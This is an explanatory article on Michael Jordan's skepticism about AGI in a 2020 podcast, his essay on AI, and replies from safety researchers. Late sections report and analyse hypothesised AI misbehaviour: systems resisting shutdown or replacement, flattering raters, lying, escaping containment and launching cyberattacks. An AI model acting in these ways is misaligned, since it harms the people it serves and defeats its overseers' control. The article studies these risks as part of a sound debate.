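# Michael I. Jordan on AGI and Superintelligence in Lex Fridman Podcast #74

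## What did Jordan say about human-level and superhuman AI in the episode?

Michael I. Jordan is a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the most influential researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. Much of his research concerns the mathematics of how far to trust such programs' conclusions and how quickly training can reach a good solution. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast, other researchers had cited him more than 170,000 times by early 2020, and he had mentored Andrew Ng, Zoubin Ghahramani and Yoshua Bengio, among others. Lex Fridman, the podcast's host and an AI researcher at MIT, released their conversation, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Michael I. Jordan* (2020), on 24 February of that year. It lasts an hour and three quarters and covers statistics, online markets, privacy and the French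 language as well as the future of AI.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

According to the basic argument that AI poses such a risk, developers may one day build systems that outdo people at planning, persuasion and research. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system pursues what people intend, a problem researchers call alignment. A system with even slightly different aims would tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. If it were capable enough, people could lose control of it permanently.

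Jordan never takes up this argument in the episode, and Fridman never puts it to him. The words "AGI", "superintelligence" and "skeptic" do not appear in the transcript, though it is easy to summarise the conversation as a skeptic's case against AGI and superintelligence. Jordan said that AI's original ambitions are centuries away, that nobody understands intelligence, and that talking about superhuman machines is a poor use of public discussion. A listener could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

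The episode's transcript comes from speech-recognition software. It has no speaker labels and garbles names (Yann LeCun appears as "Jan Lacoon"), so a few of Jordan's sentences are in doubt.

### Timing

Jordan compared machine learning with chemical engineering in the 1930s and 1940s, a practical field taking shape out of older sciences. Fridman asked whether AI's dreams and aspirations went deeper than that. Six minutes into the episode (0:06), Jordan replied that perhaps they did, "but those are 500 years from now". He compared them to an ancient Greek's thought that "it would be neat to get to the moon someday".

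Elsewhere in the conversation he put other things at other distances:

| Subject | Jordan's words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AI's "dreams and aspirations" | "500 years from now" | 0:06 |
| How the brain works | "the problem of the next few centuries" | 0:07 |
| A deep link between brain and computer | "not even for the century" | 0:10 |
| Abstraction and reasoning at the human level | "Eventually it may emerge" | 0:16 |
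| Deep understanding of language by machines | "very far away" | 1:43 |

Only the first of these includes a number for anything like AGI, and Jordan doesn't explain how he got it. It sounds like a vivid way of saying "not remotely soon". He gives no error bars for it, though about fifteen minutes later he complains that many prediction systems "have no error bars" (0:21). The line about the century is about Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-electrode company, so it isn't a forecast for AGI.

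Jordan expects researchers to eventually "start to get glimmers" of human-like reasoning, but says this is not happening now (0:16). He does not call human-level AI impossible.

### Understanding

Jordan bases his long timeline on how little we know about the brain. "I think we have no clue how the brain does computation," he said, adding that neuroscientists who study real synapses and neurons agree (0:06). He said that under an electron microscope, a single synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, looks like "a city of its own", full of ions, proteins and voltage spikes, with some of the activity reaching down to the cell's DNA. He enjoys comparisons of the brain to an economy, an immune system or a stack of arithmetic operations, "but that's not real science per se" (0:07).

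Jordan made the point strongly on purpose. He said that many young people believe the field is on the verge of a breakthrough, and that some researchers who need money for their laboratories encourage them by overselling the link to the brain (0:08). He granted that electrodes might let a person move a cursor, and he could imagine medical uses. But he said that trying to understand thought with them is like trying to work out a city's economy from emissions picked up by a satellite, without having any economic concepts (0:09).

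Jordan had held this view for years. *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014) quotes him as saying that the deep principles of neuroscience would take "decades or even hundreds of years" to understand. By 2020 his estimate no longer included decades. He may have grown more pessimistic or just been speaking more loosely.

Ignorance about the brain delays AGI only if engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it, and Jordan's own history of the field suggests they don't have to. He told Fridman that the layered networks behind modern machine learning "didn't come from neuroscience per se", and that it was a "big discovery" that they work at such scale (1:11). He had been blunter with Gomes about backpropagation, the most successful training method, which sends a signal backwards through a network's layers to adjust its parameters.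 Jordan thought it clear that the brain doesn't do this, and called the method "a step away from neural realism" that led to significant progress. So machines had already gained abilities that nobody derived from a theory of the brain.

Jordan's view of demonstrations suggests how he might reply. A computer that phones a restaurant and passes for a human, coughs included, was not a breakthrough to him because it added no scientific understanding (0:10–0:11). He wants AI to develop principles, as electrical engineering did, that let people know what they are doing and predict how a system will behave. That is a sensible standard for a mature discipline, but a much weaker guide to what machines will be able to do, which is what the argument for existential risk depends on. If anything, that argument applies most strongly to a powerful system that nobody understands.

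Jordan sounds most certain when he discusses language, but the transcript is least reliable there. At 0:13 he said that Musk knows little about AI and leads people astray by talking about it. Jordan did not say which remarks he meant, though Musk had by then been warning publicly about dangerous AI for years. Jordan then turned to programming a computer to understand natural language and hold a dialogue like the one he and Fridman were having. The transcript reads "that can happen in our lifetime", but the rest of the passage makes better sense with "can't", and transcription software easily drops the final "t".

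Jordan said that a machine could fake an understanding of language by reworking old human sentences, but that deep understanding is "not going to happen". He said the same of deeper aspects of intelligence. He did not say how a machine could show that it understood and was not faking, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

He had been more concrete in 2014. He had said he would spend a billion-dollar grant on natural language, and Gomes asked what he would do with it. Jordan said that Google's search engine would probably fail if asked for the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river, because the word "not" made the question hard. When Gomes asked whether the money might produce machines that think like people, Jordan said he would start with a smaller problem, such as answering questions about geography, and work outwards. In 2020 he said he would still choose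 language if he had "infinite time" and "really wanted to do AI" (1:42–1:43). He said he had stayed out of the field because he learned too little of it early on and it was then too late to give it a whole career.

### What the field is trying to do

Jordan also thinks that people have misdescribed the work in AI. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, wanted to put thought into a computer, which Jordan called "a perfectly valid reasonable thing to do" (0:15). But the people Jordan sees are trying to use data to make good decisions, at large scale and at a cost that makes economic sense. He said parts of the result will look intelligent because computers used to be so dumb (0:17). He described the goal as "really good working systems at planetary scale".

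Jordan objected to the name "artificial intelligence". He said McCarthy needed a label that would set him apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's science of control and feedback, which already covered most of the same ground. Jordan thought the name was a great choice for the movies but "a terrible choice" for a sober academic discipline, because "it led to promises that are not true" (0:18). When Fridman suggested reclaiming the term from its founders, Jordan said he wanted "a new word" instead.

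Jordan described much of industrial machine learning accurately. But he also said of human-level reasoning that "we're not trying to build that" (0:16). By 2020, "we" did not include OpenAI or DeepMind, prominent laboratories that had both publicly made general intelligence their goal. Jordan could fairly have made a different objection, that they did not know how to reach it.

Two terms that readers may associate with Jordan come from his 2019 essay, *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. "Human-imitative AI" is his name for the aim of building a machine with human-level intelligence, and he does not use the term in the conversation. "Intelligent infrastructure" is a web of computation, data and physical things that makes human surroundings safer and more useful. Fridman mentions it (1:33), but Jordan does not return to it in his reply.

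Fridman used the phrase "general intelligence" when he asked whether science would one day understand human intelligence well enough to set good benchmarks for general intelligence in machines (1:29). "So I don't work on these topics so much," Jordan replied, and he deferred to psychologists, who in his experience are humble about the question. They study how a baby tells a solid from a liquid, or, like Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, they catalogue oddities in human reasoning without claiming to explain reasoning as a whole. He added that a general account of intelligence would have to cover more than humans, since he considers markets intelligent too (1:31–1:33).

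### The exchange about superhuman AI

Fridman came closest to the subject of superintelligence near the end. He first asked whether the intelligence of human civilisation was growing linearly or exponentially, and Jordan declined, saying "I don't tend to answer questions like that" (1:34). Fridman then asked him to suppose, "as an axiom", that people one day create an intelligence at or above the human level, on the scale of an individual and not of a market. He asked what it would take to do that, how such a system would differ from biological human beings, and whether this was "just a stupid question".

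"It's not a stupid question, but it's science fiction," Jordan answered (1:35). He said he was happy to read science fiction and think about it from time to time, and he gave an example from his student days. Every nerve between a brain and its body is replaced with a wire, and then every wire is replaced with a radio link. The body is moved somewhere else and the brain is put in a vat. The links are then cut one at a time, and the puzzle is where the person is when the last one has gone. Jordan said puzzles like this are fun, and he thought every 18-year-old should take philosophy classes and think about them.

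Jordan then conceded that "everyone should think about what could happen in society that's kind of bad" (1:36), but he did not think it was "the right thing for most of us that are my age group". He said there were too many present "challenges and dangers and real things to build", and that people like him should not spend too much time on science fiction, "at least in public fora like this". One of the two men then suggested "over beers in private". Without speaker labels it is unclear which, though the joke that follows, about not revealing where one drinks, sounds like the other man's reply.

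Jordan discusses the subject for about two minutes in total. He gives no reason to think that a superhuman system would be safe or that people could control it, perhaps because Fridman had asked how to build one and what it would be like. He offers a judgement about how senior researchers should spend their public time, which depends heavily on when he expects superhuman AI to arrive. Present problems come first almost automatically if it is 500 years away, but the judgement needs a separate defence if it might arrive within a working lifetime, and Jordan doesn't give one in the episode.

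Jordan gave a little more of his reasoning in the 2014 interview, when Gomes asked him about the singularity, the idea that self-improving technology will soon transform the world beyond recognition. He said that he would be "entertained just like when I read science fiction". He saw the subject as part philosophy and part literature, and complained that its adherents "don't produce algorithmic ideas as far as I can tell". That may well justify leaving the singularity out of a machine-learning seminar, but it does little to rebut a warning about risk, which can be correct even if it doesn't help anyone build anything.

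Jordan did not say in this exchange which present dangers he meant, but he raised some likely ones elsewhere in the conversation. He would not trust a neural network's prediction of a heart attack just because "some number" had passed 0.7, and he would want to ask what-if questions and talk to a doctor about what the data left out (0:21–0:22). He also objected to companies that know things about people and can exploit them (0:46), and to the harm that anonymous commenters do (0:54).

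Two of Jordan's remarks about his general outlook come from that discussion of personal data, and it would be misleading to apply them to superhuman AI. He said "I'm not a pessimist, I'm very much an optimist, my nature" (0:54) while arguing that Silicon Valley had taken the wrong path by trying to predict people from the data they leave behind. He wished for "sober discussions in the middle", between exuberant technologists and people who think no technology is good, after an answer about privacy (0:59). He had made a similar appeal about AI research much earlier, when he said that personalities "a little bit too ready to promise the moon" had too much influence (0:19). They did attract young people to the field, he said, but many arrived with misconceptions they had to unlearn.

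## What does Jordan want built instead, and why?

Jordan set out his alternative in *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, which he posted on Medium in April 2018, two years before the podcast. Wright (2018) announced the essay in mid-May in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the Computing Community Consortium's blog. Harvard Data Science Review published the essay in its first issue in the summer of 2019, along with eleven commentaries and Jordan's rejoinder, "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics", which contains most of his case for markets.

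### The ultrasound

Jordan opens the essay with a story from about fourteen years earlier, which the Conversable Economist blog post *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) quotes at length. When Jordan's wife was pregnant, a geneticist pointed to white spots around the fetus's heart on an ultrasound and said they were markers for Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, could tell the couple for certain, but it had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

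Jordan looked for the source of the numbers and found that UK researchers had established the link between spots and Down syndrome a decade earlier, on a machine with a few hundred fewer pixels per square inch. He suspected that the newer machine was showing specks of noise that the old one would have missed. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why Down syndrome diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test, and a healthy girl was born a few months later.

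An example with invented numbers shows how much harm this kind of mistake can do. Suppose the old machine finds spots in 100 of every 10,000 fetuses, and 5 of those 100 have Down syndrome, a risk of 1 in 20. The new machine finds the same 100 and also picks up harmless specks in 1,900 healthy fetuses. Now 2,000 couples hear that their risk is 1 in 20, when it is 1 in 400. If they all choose amniocentesis, the test will kill about seven fetuses, nearly all of them healthy, to find five cases. With the old machine, amniocentesis would have killed one fetus for every 15 cases it found.

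The UK figure lacked what database researchers call provenance: information about where data came from, what people inferred from it, and whether those inferences still apply. The figure may have been correct for the UK machine, but Jordan objects that the medical system used it in a new setting without passing along the conditions that made it true.

The healthy baby is weak evidence that Jordan was right, since even by the geneticist's figure, 19 out of 20 such babies would have been healthy. Her remark about the new machine is better evidence. Jordan also says that many thousands of people worldwide got the same diagnosis that day and that some babies died needlessly, but he bases this on a rough calculation that he doesn't show.

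### Three aims, one name

Jordan thinks people overlook problems like this one because they use the label "AI" for three different aims. The first is human-imitative AI, the pursuit of human-level intelligence. The second is intelligence augmentation (IA), the use of computation and data to extend human abilities. For example, a search engine extends memory, and translation software lets people talk without sharing a language. The third is intelligent infrastructure (II), which connects computation and data to the physical world. A medical system of this kind would move data between clinics, laboratories and devices and track where it came from, much as banks track money. It might have warned the geneticist about the new machine.

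The boundaries between these categories are blurry. David Donoho, a Stanford statistician, wrote in a commentary that much recent AI is "recycled intelligence", in which a computer makes new decisions by reusing records of what people did when they faced a task. Donoho said this "does not deserve to be called augmented intelligence", because it doesn't extend the range of things humans can do. Jordan called the phrase "spot-on" for supervised learning, in which a program trains on examples with the right answers attached. But translation software, one of Jordan's own examples of IA, learned largely from human translations, so it may not qualify by Donoho's standard. A traveller who speaks no Japanese would probably still call it IA, because it lets them understand what they otherwise couldn't.

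### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Jordan's central argument is that success in human-imitative AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving the problems of IA and II.

Jordan uses self-driving cars to argue that imitating human intelligence isn't enough. Even if every car drove as well as a careful person, a city would still have traffic jams. A good road system has to coordinate millions of drivers, and Jordan expects it to look more like air-traffic control than like today's crowd of inattentive drivers.

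This is a good argument about a machine that imitates a driver. It is much weaker against a machine with human-level intelligence in all areas, because humans designed air-traffic control too. The ultrasound story has the same problem. The Jordans avoided a risky test because a clever person asked where a number came from, and a machine that could do the same in every clinic would have been very useful. It would still have needed records of which device took which images and doctors willing to act on its advice, which intelligence alone doesn't supply.

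Jordan uses the history of chemical engineering to argue that we don't need human-level AI to solve other problems. Chemical engineers did not first create an artificial chemist and then ask it to design their factories. They built factories, some of which exploded, and worked out the principles as they went. He is right that they didn't need an artificial chemist. But the people he is answering say that human-level AI would be the *best* way to solve other problems, which can be true even if it isn't the only way. Artificial chemists weren't available in the 1930s, but if one had cost less than a chemist's wages, chemical companies would presumably have bought thousands.

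Jordan also considers a stronger argument, that an AI could correct human failings as well as copy human strengths, and could scale up to problems of any size. He answers that this is science fiction and shouldn't be the main strategy for problems that people already have. His advice is sensible if such an AI is centuries away, but not if it is five years away.

Several of his premises therefore depend on AI staying weak. He assumes that machines won't soon do engineering and research for themselves, and that waiting for them would leave urgent problems unsolved for a very long time. Others would hold even if AI became very strong. Road space and hospital beds would still be scarce, people would still disagree about who should get them, and a figure from one ultrasound machine would still be wrong for another. His argument also leaves open whether anyone will build human-level AI, since companies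 build plenty of things that infrastructure doesn't need.

### Markets as a kind of intelligence

Brendan McCord, a technologist who had worked on AI for the US Department of Defense, asked in a commentary what should guide researchers if not the brain. McCord found it "exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be".

Jordan answered with a story about Martian computer scientists who look down at Earth for ideas. They find human brains dauntingly complicated, but then notice that almost every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, day after day. No one is in charge. Many small businesses make local decisions, each with a small part of the total information, and the food arrives. The system adapts to bad weather, works in villages and big cities, and has run for thousands of years "with no software updates needed". Jordan thinks the Martians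 would call it intelligent, and he made the same argument to Fridman without the story (1:31–1:33).

Whether a market is intelligent depends partly on how one defines the word. Nobody can ask a market a question or give it an unfamiliar problem, and existing markets depend on the decisions of intelligent people. Jordan replies that many of those decisions take little thought, so engineers could imitate them with simple software and concentrate on the whole system. Markets of AI agents would bring their own risks. His practical proposal doesn't depend on calling markets intelligent. He wants microeconomics to join computer science and statistics as an equal partner in the field now called AI.

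Jordan's argument starts from recommender systems, software that uses data about many people's choices to suggest items to a person. These work well for books, because a publisher can print more copies of a popular one, but they can fail badly when what they recommend is scarce. Jordan gives the example of an app that recommends routes to the airport. It helps when few people use it, but once most drivers have it, it may send them all down the same road.

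The numbers in this illustration are not Jordan's. There are 1,000 drivers and two roads. Road A takes 10 + *x*/50 minutes when *x* drivers use it, and road B always takes 25 minutes.

| What happens | Drivers on A | Minutes on A | Average minutes, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app sends everyone down A | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Drivers switch until neither road is faster | 750 | 25 | 25 |
| A toll keeps some drivers off A | 375 | 17.5 | 22.2 |

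An app with live traffic data would cut drivers' trips from 30 minutes to 25, but everyone could get 25 minutes by taking road B, so road A saves no time. This happens because each extra driver on A slows every other driver there by a fiftieth of a minute and has no reason to take that delay into account. With 375 drivers on A, those delays total 7.5 minutes. Adding the extra driver's own 17.5 minutes gives 25, the same as road B, so moving anyone to the other road can't lower the average. A toll that the marginal driver considers equivalent to 7.5 minutes produces this split.

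The app could also assign 375 drivers to road A, but its operator wouldn't know which ones to pick. Suppose 375 drivers are in a hurry and value each minute at $1, while the other 625 value it at 20 cents. A $3 toll puts the hurried drivers on A, and the time they save compared with B is worth about $2,800 to them in total. If the app picked 375 drivers at random, the same number of saved minutes would be worth about $1,400. To set the toll, the operator has to learn roughly how demand responds to the price, but not why any particular driver is in a hurry.

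Jordan's main objection to the big technology companies is that they assume computers should work out what people want from data about them, which he calls "absurd". In his view, people's wants are too detailed and change too quickly, and a company that could track them would be prying into private thoughts. He prefers a two-way market, in which both sides see and choose each other. In his version, street segments bid for drivers, and drivers decide on the spot how much of a hurry they are in. Diners and restaurants would find each other in a similar way, with recommender systems narrowing tens of thousands of options on each side.

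Tolls favour people with money as well as people in a hurry. Jordan has drivers pay "in some currency", so a city could perhaps give everyone equal credits. If all the drivers valued their time equally, the toll would leave them no better off than the 25-minute outcome, and the whole gain would go to whoever collected the money. Jordan accepts that markets need regulation. He compares them to gravity, which sometimes makes bridges fall down but which no civil engineer can ignore.

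### Musicians and advertisers

Jordan's main example was music. Many people make good music on laptops and find plenty of listeners online, but few of these musicians earn a living from it. He would give each musician a map showing where people had listened that week (0:27). If a promoter in Providence could verify 10,000 plays there, the musician could play a show in the city for perhaps $20,000. Three such shows a year would start to make a career. A fan might pay $9,000 for a performance at a daughter's wedding, and others could buy a signed T-shirt with one click. The company connecting musicians with promoters and fans would take 5% and need no advertising (0:28).

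Jordan said that a musician might reach $100,000 a year this way, and that AI would then create jobs. But a map of listeners doesn't create more fans or give them more money. For 100,000 musicians to earn that much, fans would have to spend $10 billion a year, and the company's cut would be $500 million. Jordan offered the idea as a thought experiment and said that parts of it would fail, bad people would join and some would misuse the data.

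His criticism of advertising rests on the same idea. He thinks Google and Facebook copied the television companies by giving the service away and selling the audience, when they should have connected the people who make things with the people who want them. A company that earns money from clicks wants more clicks, and he thought it "pretty much hopeless" to use AI to sort out the bad ones afterwards (0:36). He would rather announce that he was going to Mumbai, let a well-matched local offer him a guide to that week's best events, and pay about $100 for it.

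Jordan didn't want to abolish advertising. If someone invents a great vacuum cleaner, a recommender system won't find it, because nobody has bought it yet. An expensive advertisement shows shoppers that the maker believes in the product enough to risk real money on it (0:41). Jordan complained that online advertisements are now too cheap to show this.

Fridman asked whether software might learn people's tastes by talking to them instead of watching what they click on. Jordan said he wasn't against it, so long as people had transparency and control (0:55–0:56). This concession is important because much of his case against prediction assumes that companies must guess from old clicks, such as the one he had made that morning, while sleepy, on a story about the Queen of England. An assistant that could ask him what he liked would avoid that problem, though he would still have to trust the company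 behind it.

Jordan disclosed that he worked with both of the companies he used as favourable examples. He was working one day a week at Amazon, which he praised for understanding markets better than Facebook did (0:40). He also sat on the board of UnitedMasters, a music company that had signed 100,000 artists and placed their songs with the NBA, the American basketball league (0:49). These ties gave him a stake in some of what he argued for, but they don't make his argument wrong.

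### What changed between the essay and the episode

In both the essay and the episode, Jordan compares the field to early chemical engineering and calls superhuman AI science fiction. But in the essay he says only that human-imitative AI is very far off, while in the episode he gives the figure of 500 years and says flatly that a deep understanding of language is "not going to happen".

Jordan is more generous in the rejoinder. He calls the scientific study of the brain one of the grandest challenges science has taken on, and human-imitative AI "equally grand and worthy". He adds that he doesn't want the essay read as an argument against working on it. He also says that far-out science fiction has some value, because it lets people think about the long-term consequences of technology. A reader who knew only the podcast might think he considered the whole subject a waste of time.

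In the rejoinder, he also predicted that companies would soon announce, with much publicity, that they had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He wanted researchers to retire the test before then because it "incentivizes fakery".

### The critics

Most of the commentators agreed with Jordan's framing. Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article*, praised the call for an engineering discipline whose systems work as claimed, but thought Jordan had left out a lesson from history and a crucial part of the engineering challenge. Jordan took this commentary as a return to old quarrels between AI and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and said he belonged to neither camp.

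McCord also complained that Jordan contradicted himself about whether there was a revolution. Jordan answered that cheap data, computing power and better analysis were revolutionary forces, but that a revolution would require solutions to the problems they had created. This resolves the contradiction, but it also makes his title a claim about how well society has adapted, which could be true even if AI were progressing very fast.

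Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, was more worried about people. He wrote that modern AI is too powerful to leave to "the likes of Homo sapiens", and wanted researchers to model human lapses so that software could compensate for them. Jordan liked the phrase and agreed that people are easily fooled by false positives. But he said the proposal was just intelligence augmentation described differently, and suggested the name "stupidity mitigation". He had hoped an economist would take up his remarks about microeconomics. Lo's worry still matters for Jordan's markets, because a driver who misjudges how much a faster trip is worth will also bid the wrong amount for it.

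Stephen Hanson, a psychologist and brain scientist at Rutgers University, disagreed more directly. He answered the Medium essay with a rebuttal whose title begins "AI: Nope, the revolution is here". He and Jordan debated it in June 2021, sixteen months after the podcast. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) has the transcript.

Hanson described meeting Google researchers at a conference, probably in 2017, whose software translated phenomenally well. They had no theory of grammar and hadn't worked with a linguist. Jordan said, "I think this won't be very successful in the real-world." Hanson replied that it already was and that people used it all the time, and Jordan moved on to which companies had the best business models. Hanson found the researchers' ignorance frightening, but his point was that the software worked anyway. He thought large networks had emergent properties, meaning abilities nobody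 could predict from the statistics that went into them. His example was a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself until it beat its creator, who didn't know how it did so.

Hanson and Jordan disagreed over whether deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, was an important advance in its own right. When Hanson put it that way, Jordan said "Yup." Hanson was not predicting AGI. He said nobody would find a network with 70 trillion adjustable weights that suddenly became intelligent, and he expected another backlash against neural networks.

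Jordan called DeepMind's game-playing systems a "parlour trick" with beautiful mathematics underneath, but said its work on predicting protein shapes was good science and a real contribution. He insisted, though, that the protein work was "not AI", because it combined optimisation with biological knowledge. That fits McCarthy's original meaning of the term. But if every success is optimisation plus something else, it is hard to say what would count as progress towards AI. Jordan was scornful of the idea of solving intelligence first and using it to solve everything else, which he attributed to DeepMind's chief executive. He said chemical engineers would never have waited for an artificial intelligence to build their factories.

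By then, "autonomy" was the word he disliked most. He said that planes that each decided where to fly would probably cause chaos, and that people should want machines that communicate and cooperate. Hanson suggested that self-driving cars could negotiate in a market, and Jordan largely agreed, adding that a market can limit the damage bad actors do. Near the end, Jordan said he was not comfortable with "autonomous robots that might go 'haywire' and do who knows what". He meant this as a reason to start from human needs, and he didn't say what anyone should do if other people build the robots anyway.

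## How do AI safety researchers answer these arguments?

No AI safety researcher seems to have published a reply to the episode, but Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, replied to the essay soon after it appeared. He discussed it on 23 April 2018 in *The Alignment Newsletter #3* (Shah, 2018), which summarised new work for people who study alignment. Other safety researchers have answered the same arguments when other people made them.

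Shah agreed with much of the essay. Although he worked on the risks of human-level AI, he thought the media overhyped them. He also expected engineers to make progress on self-driving cars without first building human-level AI. But he didn't see why human-level AI wouldn't be enough to build them, since it could "just do whatever humans would do to build self-driving cars". He said one possible answer was that nobody knows how to give an AI all the data that people have, and he wished Jordan had engaged with the question.

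Shah suspected that he and Jordan disagreed about either how close human-imitative AI was or how early to start thinking about its risks. People who agree on how close it is can still disagree about how early to start.

### Too far off

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* in October 2019, four months before the episode. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes at length from its chapter on the debate over AI risk. Russell was answering Andrew Ng, a researcher Jordan had mentored, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that when to start preparing for a problem depends on how long the preparation takes as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068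 to start working on it.

If it takes 40 years to learn how to control a superintelligent machine, someone who is certain that the machine is 500 years away can wait 460 years before starting. But if they think there is a 5% chance of it arriving within 40 years, there is up to a 5% chance that starting now is already too late. Russell's argument therefore doesn't refute Jordan if Jordan is sure of his 500 years, but it makes his lack of error bars a serious problem.

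Other researchers were much less sure than Jordan. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cite a 2016 survey of people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45 years. They could all have been wrong, but Jordan would need a strong argument to rule out nearly everything they thought possible.

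Russell had made a related argument with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016). They were replying to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had asked colleagues when they expected superintelligence. About two-thirds had said it was more than 25 years away, which Etzioni called "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and he concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat. But Russell had given that answer himself and was worried anyway. He and Dafoe said that by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change.

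They also told the story of Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert who can't see how to do something may have little idea how soon somebody else will. One story doesn't prove much, though, since experts have also expected plenty of technologies far too early.

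Jordan's best answer is that early preparation may be useless. An ancient Greek who worried about the dangers of going to the moon could have spent a lifetime on the problem without learning that space has no air. We know what an asteroid is and where it is going, but in 2020 nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would look like.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another researcher Jordan had mentored, gave a partial reply in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He pointed out that laws, regulators and treaties can take decades to set up, and that people can begin that work before they know the technical details. This argument is convincing if AGI might be 20 years away, but not if it is certainly 500 years away.

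Others have defended Jordan's priorities without his timeline. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that alignment is an unsolved problem and that building superintelligence without solving it would be extremely risky. It still concludes that more urgent harms should come first, because general intelligence seemed remote and researchers have limited resources. One of its main reasons was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of a human technician, but that claim is now out of date.

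In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026), Bengio said that "the dangers are real and imminent", while granting that the future was uncertain and debated. If the dangers are imminent, the case for starting work now doesn't depend on Russell's asteroid analogy.

The two sides may have disagreed less in practice than they seemed to. Russell ends his chapter with a joke in which skeptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem without anyone panicking. Jordan conceded to Fridman that everyone should think about what could go wrong, and objected mainly to senior researchers like himself doing much of it in public.

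### Building without understanding

Jordan also argued that AGI must be distant because nobody understands how the brain computes. Bengio's 2024 essay responds that engineers design how a modern AI system learns, but not what it ends up doing. What it learns is so complex and opaque that they struggle to detect intentions they never meant to give it. Bengio thought asking whether such a system has "true" intelligence was a distraction, because the risk depends on what it can achieve.

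In September 2026, Bengio explained in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* how training might lead AI agents to escape containment and launch cyberattacks, as they had in incidents over the previous months. A model first learns to imitate human writing. People write in pursuit of goals, so the model picks up patterns that carry those goals. Developers then train it by trial and error, rewarding it for getting checkable answers right, completing tasks with software tools and pleasing human raters. They adjust the network to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

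A model can learn unwanted behavior from each kind of reward. Raters often prefer text that tells them what they want to hear, so the model learns to flatter them. A system that is good at finding ways to reach its goals may also start protecting itself without being asked. Bengio says that words like "seek" are shorthand for this mechanism and that his argument doesn't depend on the systems being conscious.

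He presents these explanations as hypotheses, and the incidents alone aren't enough to show which is right. A model might resist replacement because that helps it finish a task, or because it was trained on many stories in which characters try to stay alive. The cause matters for his prediction that such behaviour could become more severe as models improve. Better planning makes the first kind of resistance worse, while changing the training text might reduce the second.

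Critch and Krueger quote an early version of this worry from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In 1960 Wiener described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner by filling warehouses with bottles nobody would buy. Building such a factory wouldn't require a theory of intelligence. Wiener warned that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure they gave it the right purpose.

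Bengio's reply defeats this argument as Jordan made it, because training can produce abilities that nobody understands. Jordan could answer that systems nobody understands are unreliable, and that an unreliable machine would soon fail if it tried to take over the world. That answer would depend on how well the machines work, which people can test without waiting for neuroscience.

Jordan and Bengio also want some of the same things. Jordan asked for an engineering discipline whose practitioners can predict what their systems will do. Bengio told the Security Council that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy, under licences like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

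### Distraction

Jordan thought present dangers deserved senior researchers' public time more than science fiction did. Many people have since made the broader claim that talk of extinction makes the public care less about the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

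Hoes and Gilardi ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

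Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted *p*-value indicates how easily chance could produce a result this strong, after correcting for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
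| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
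| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

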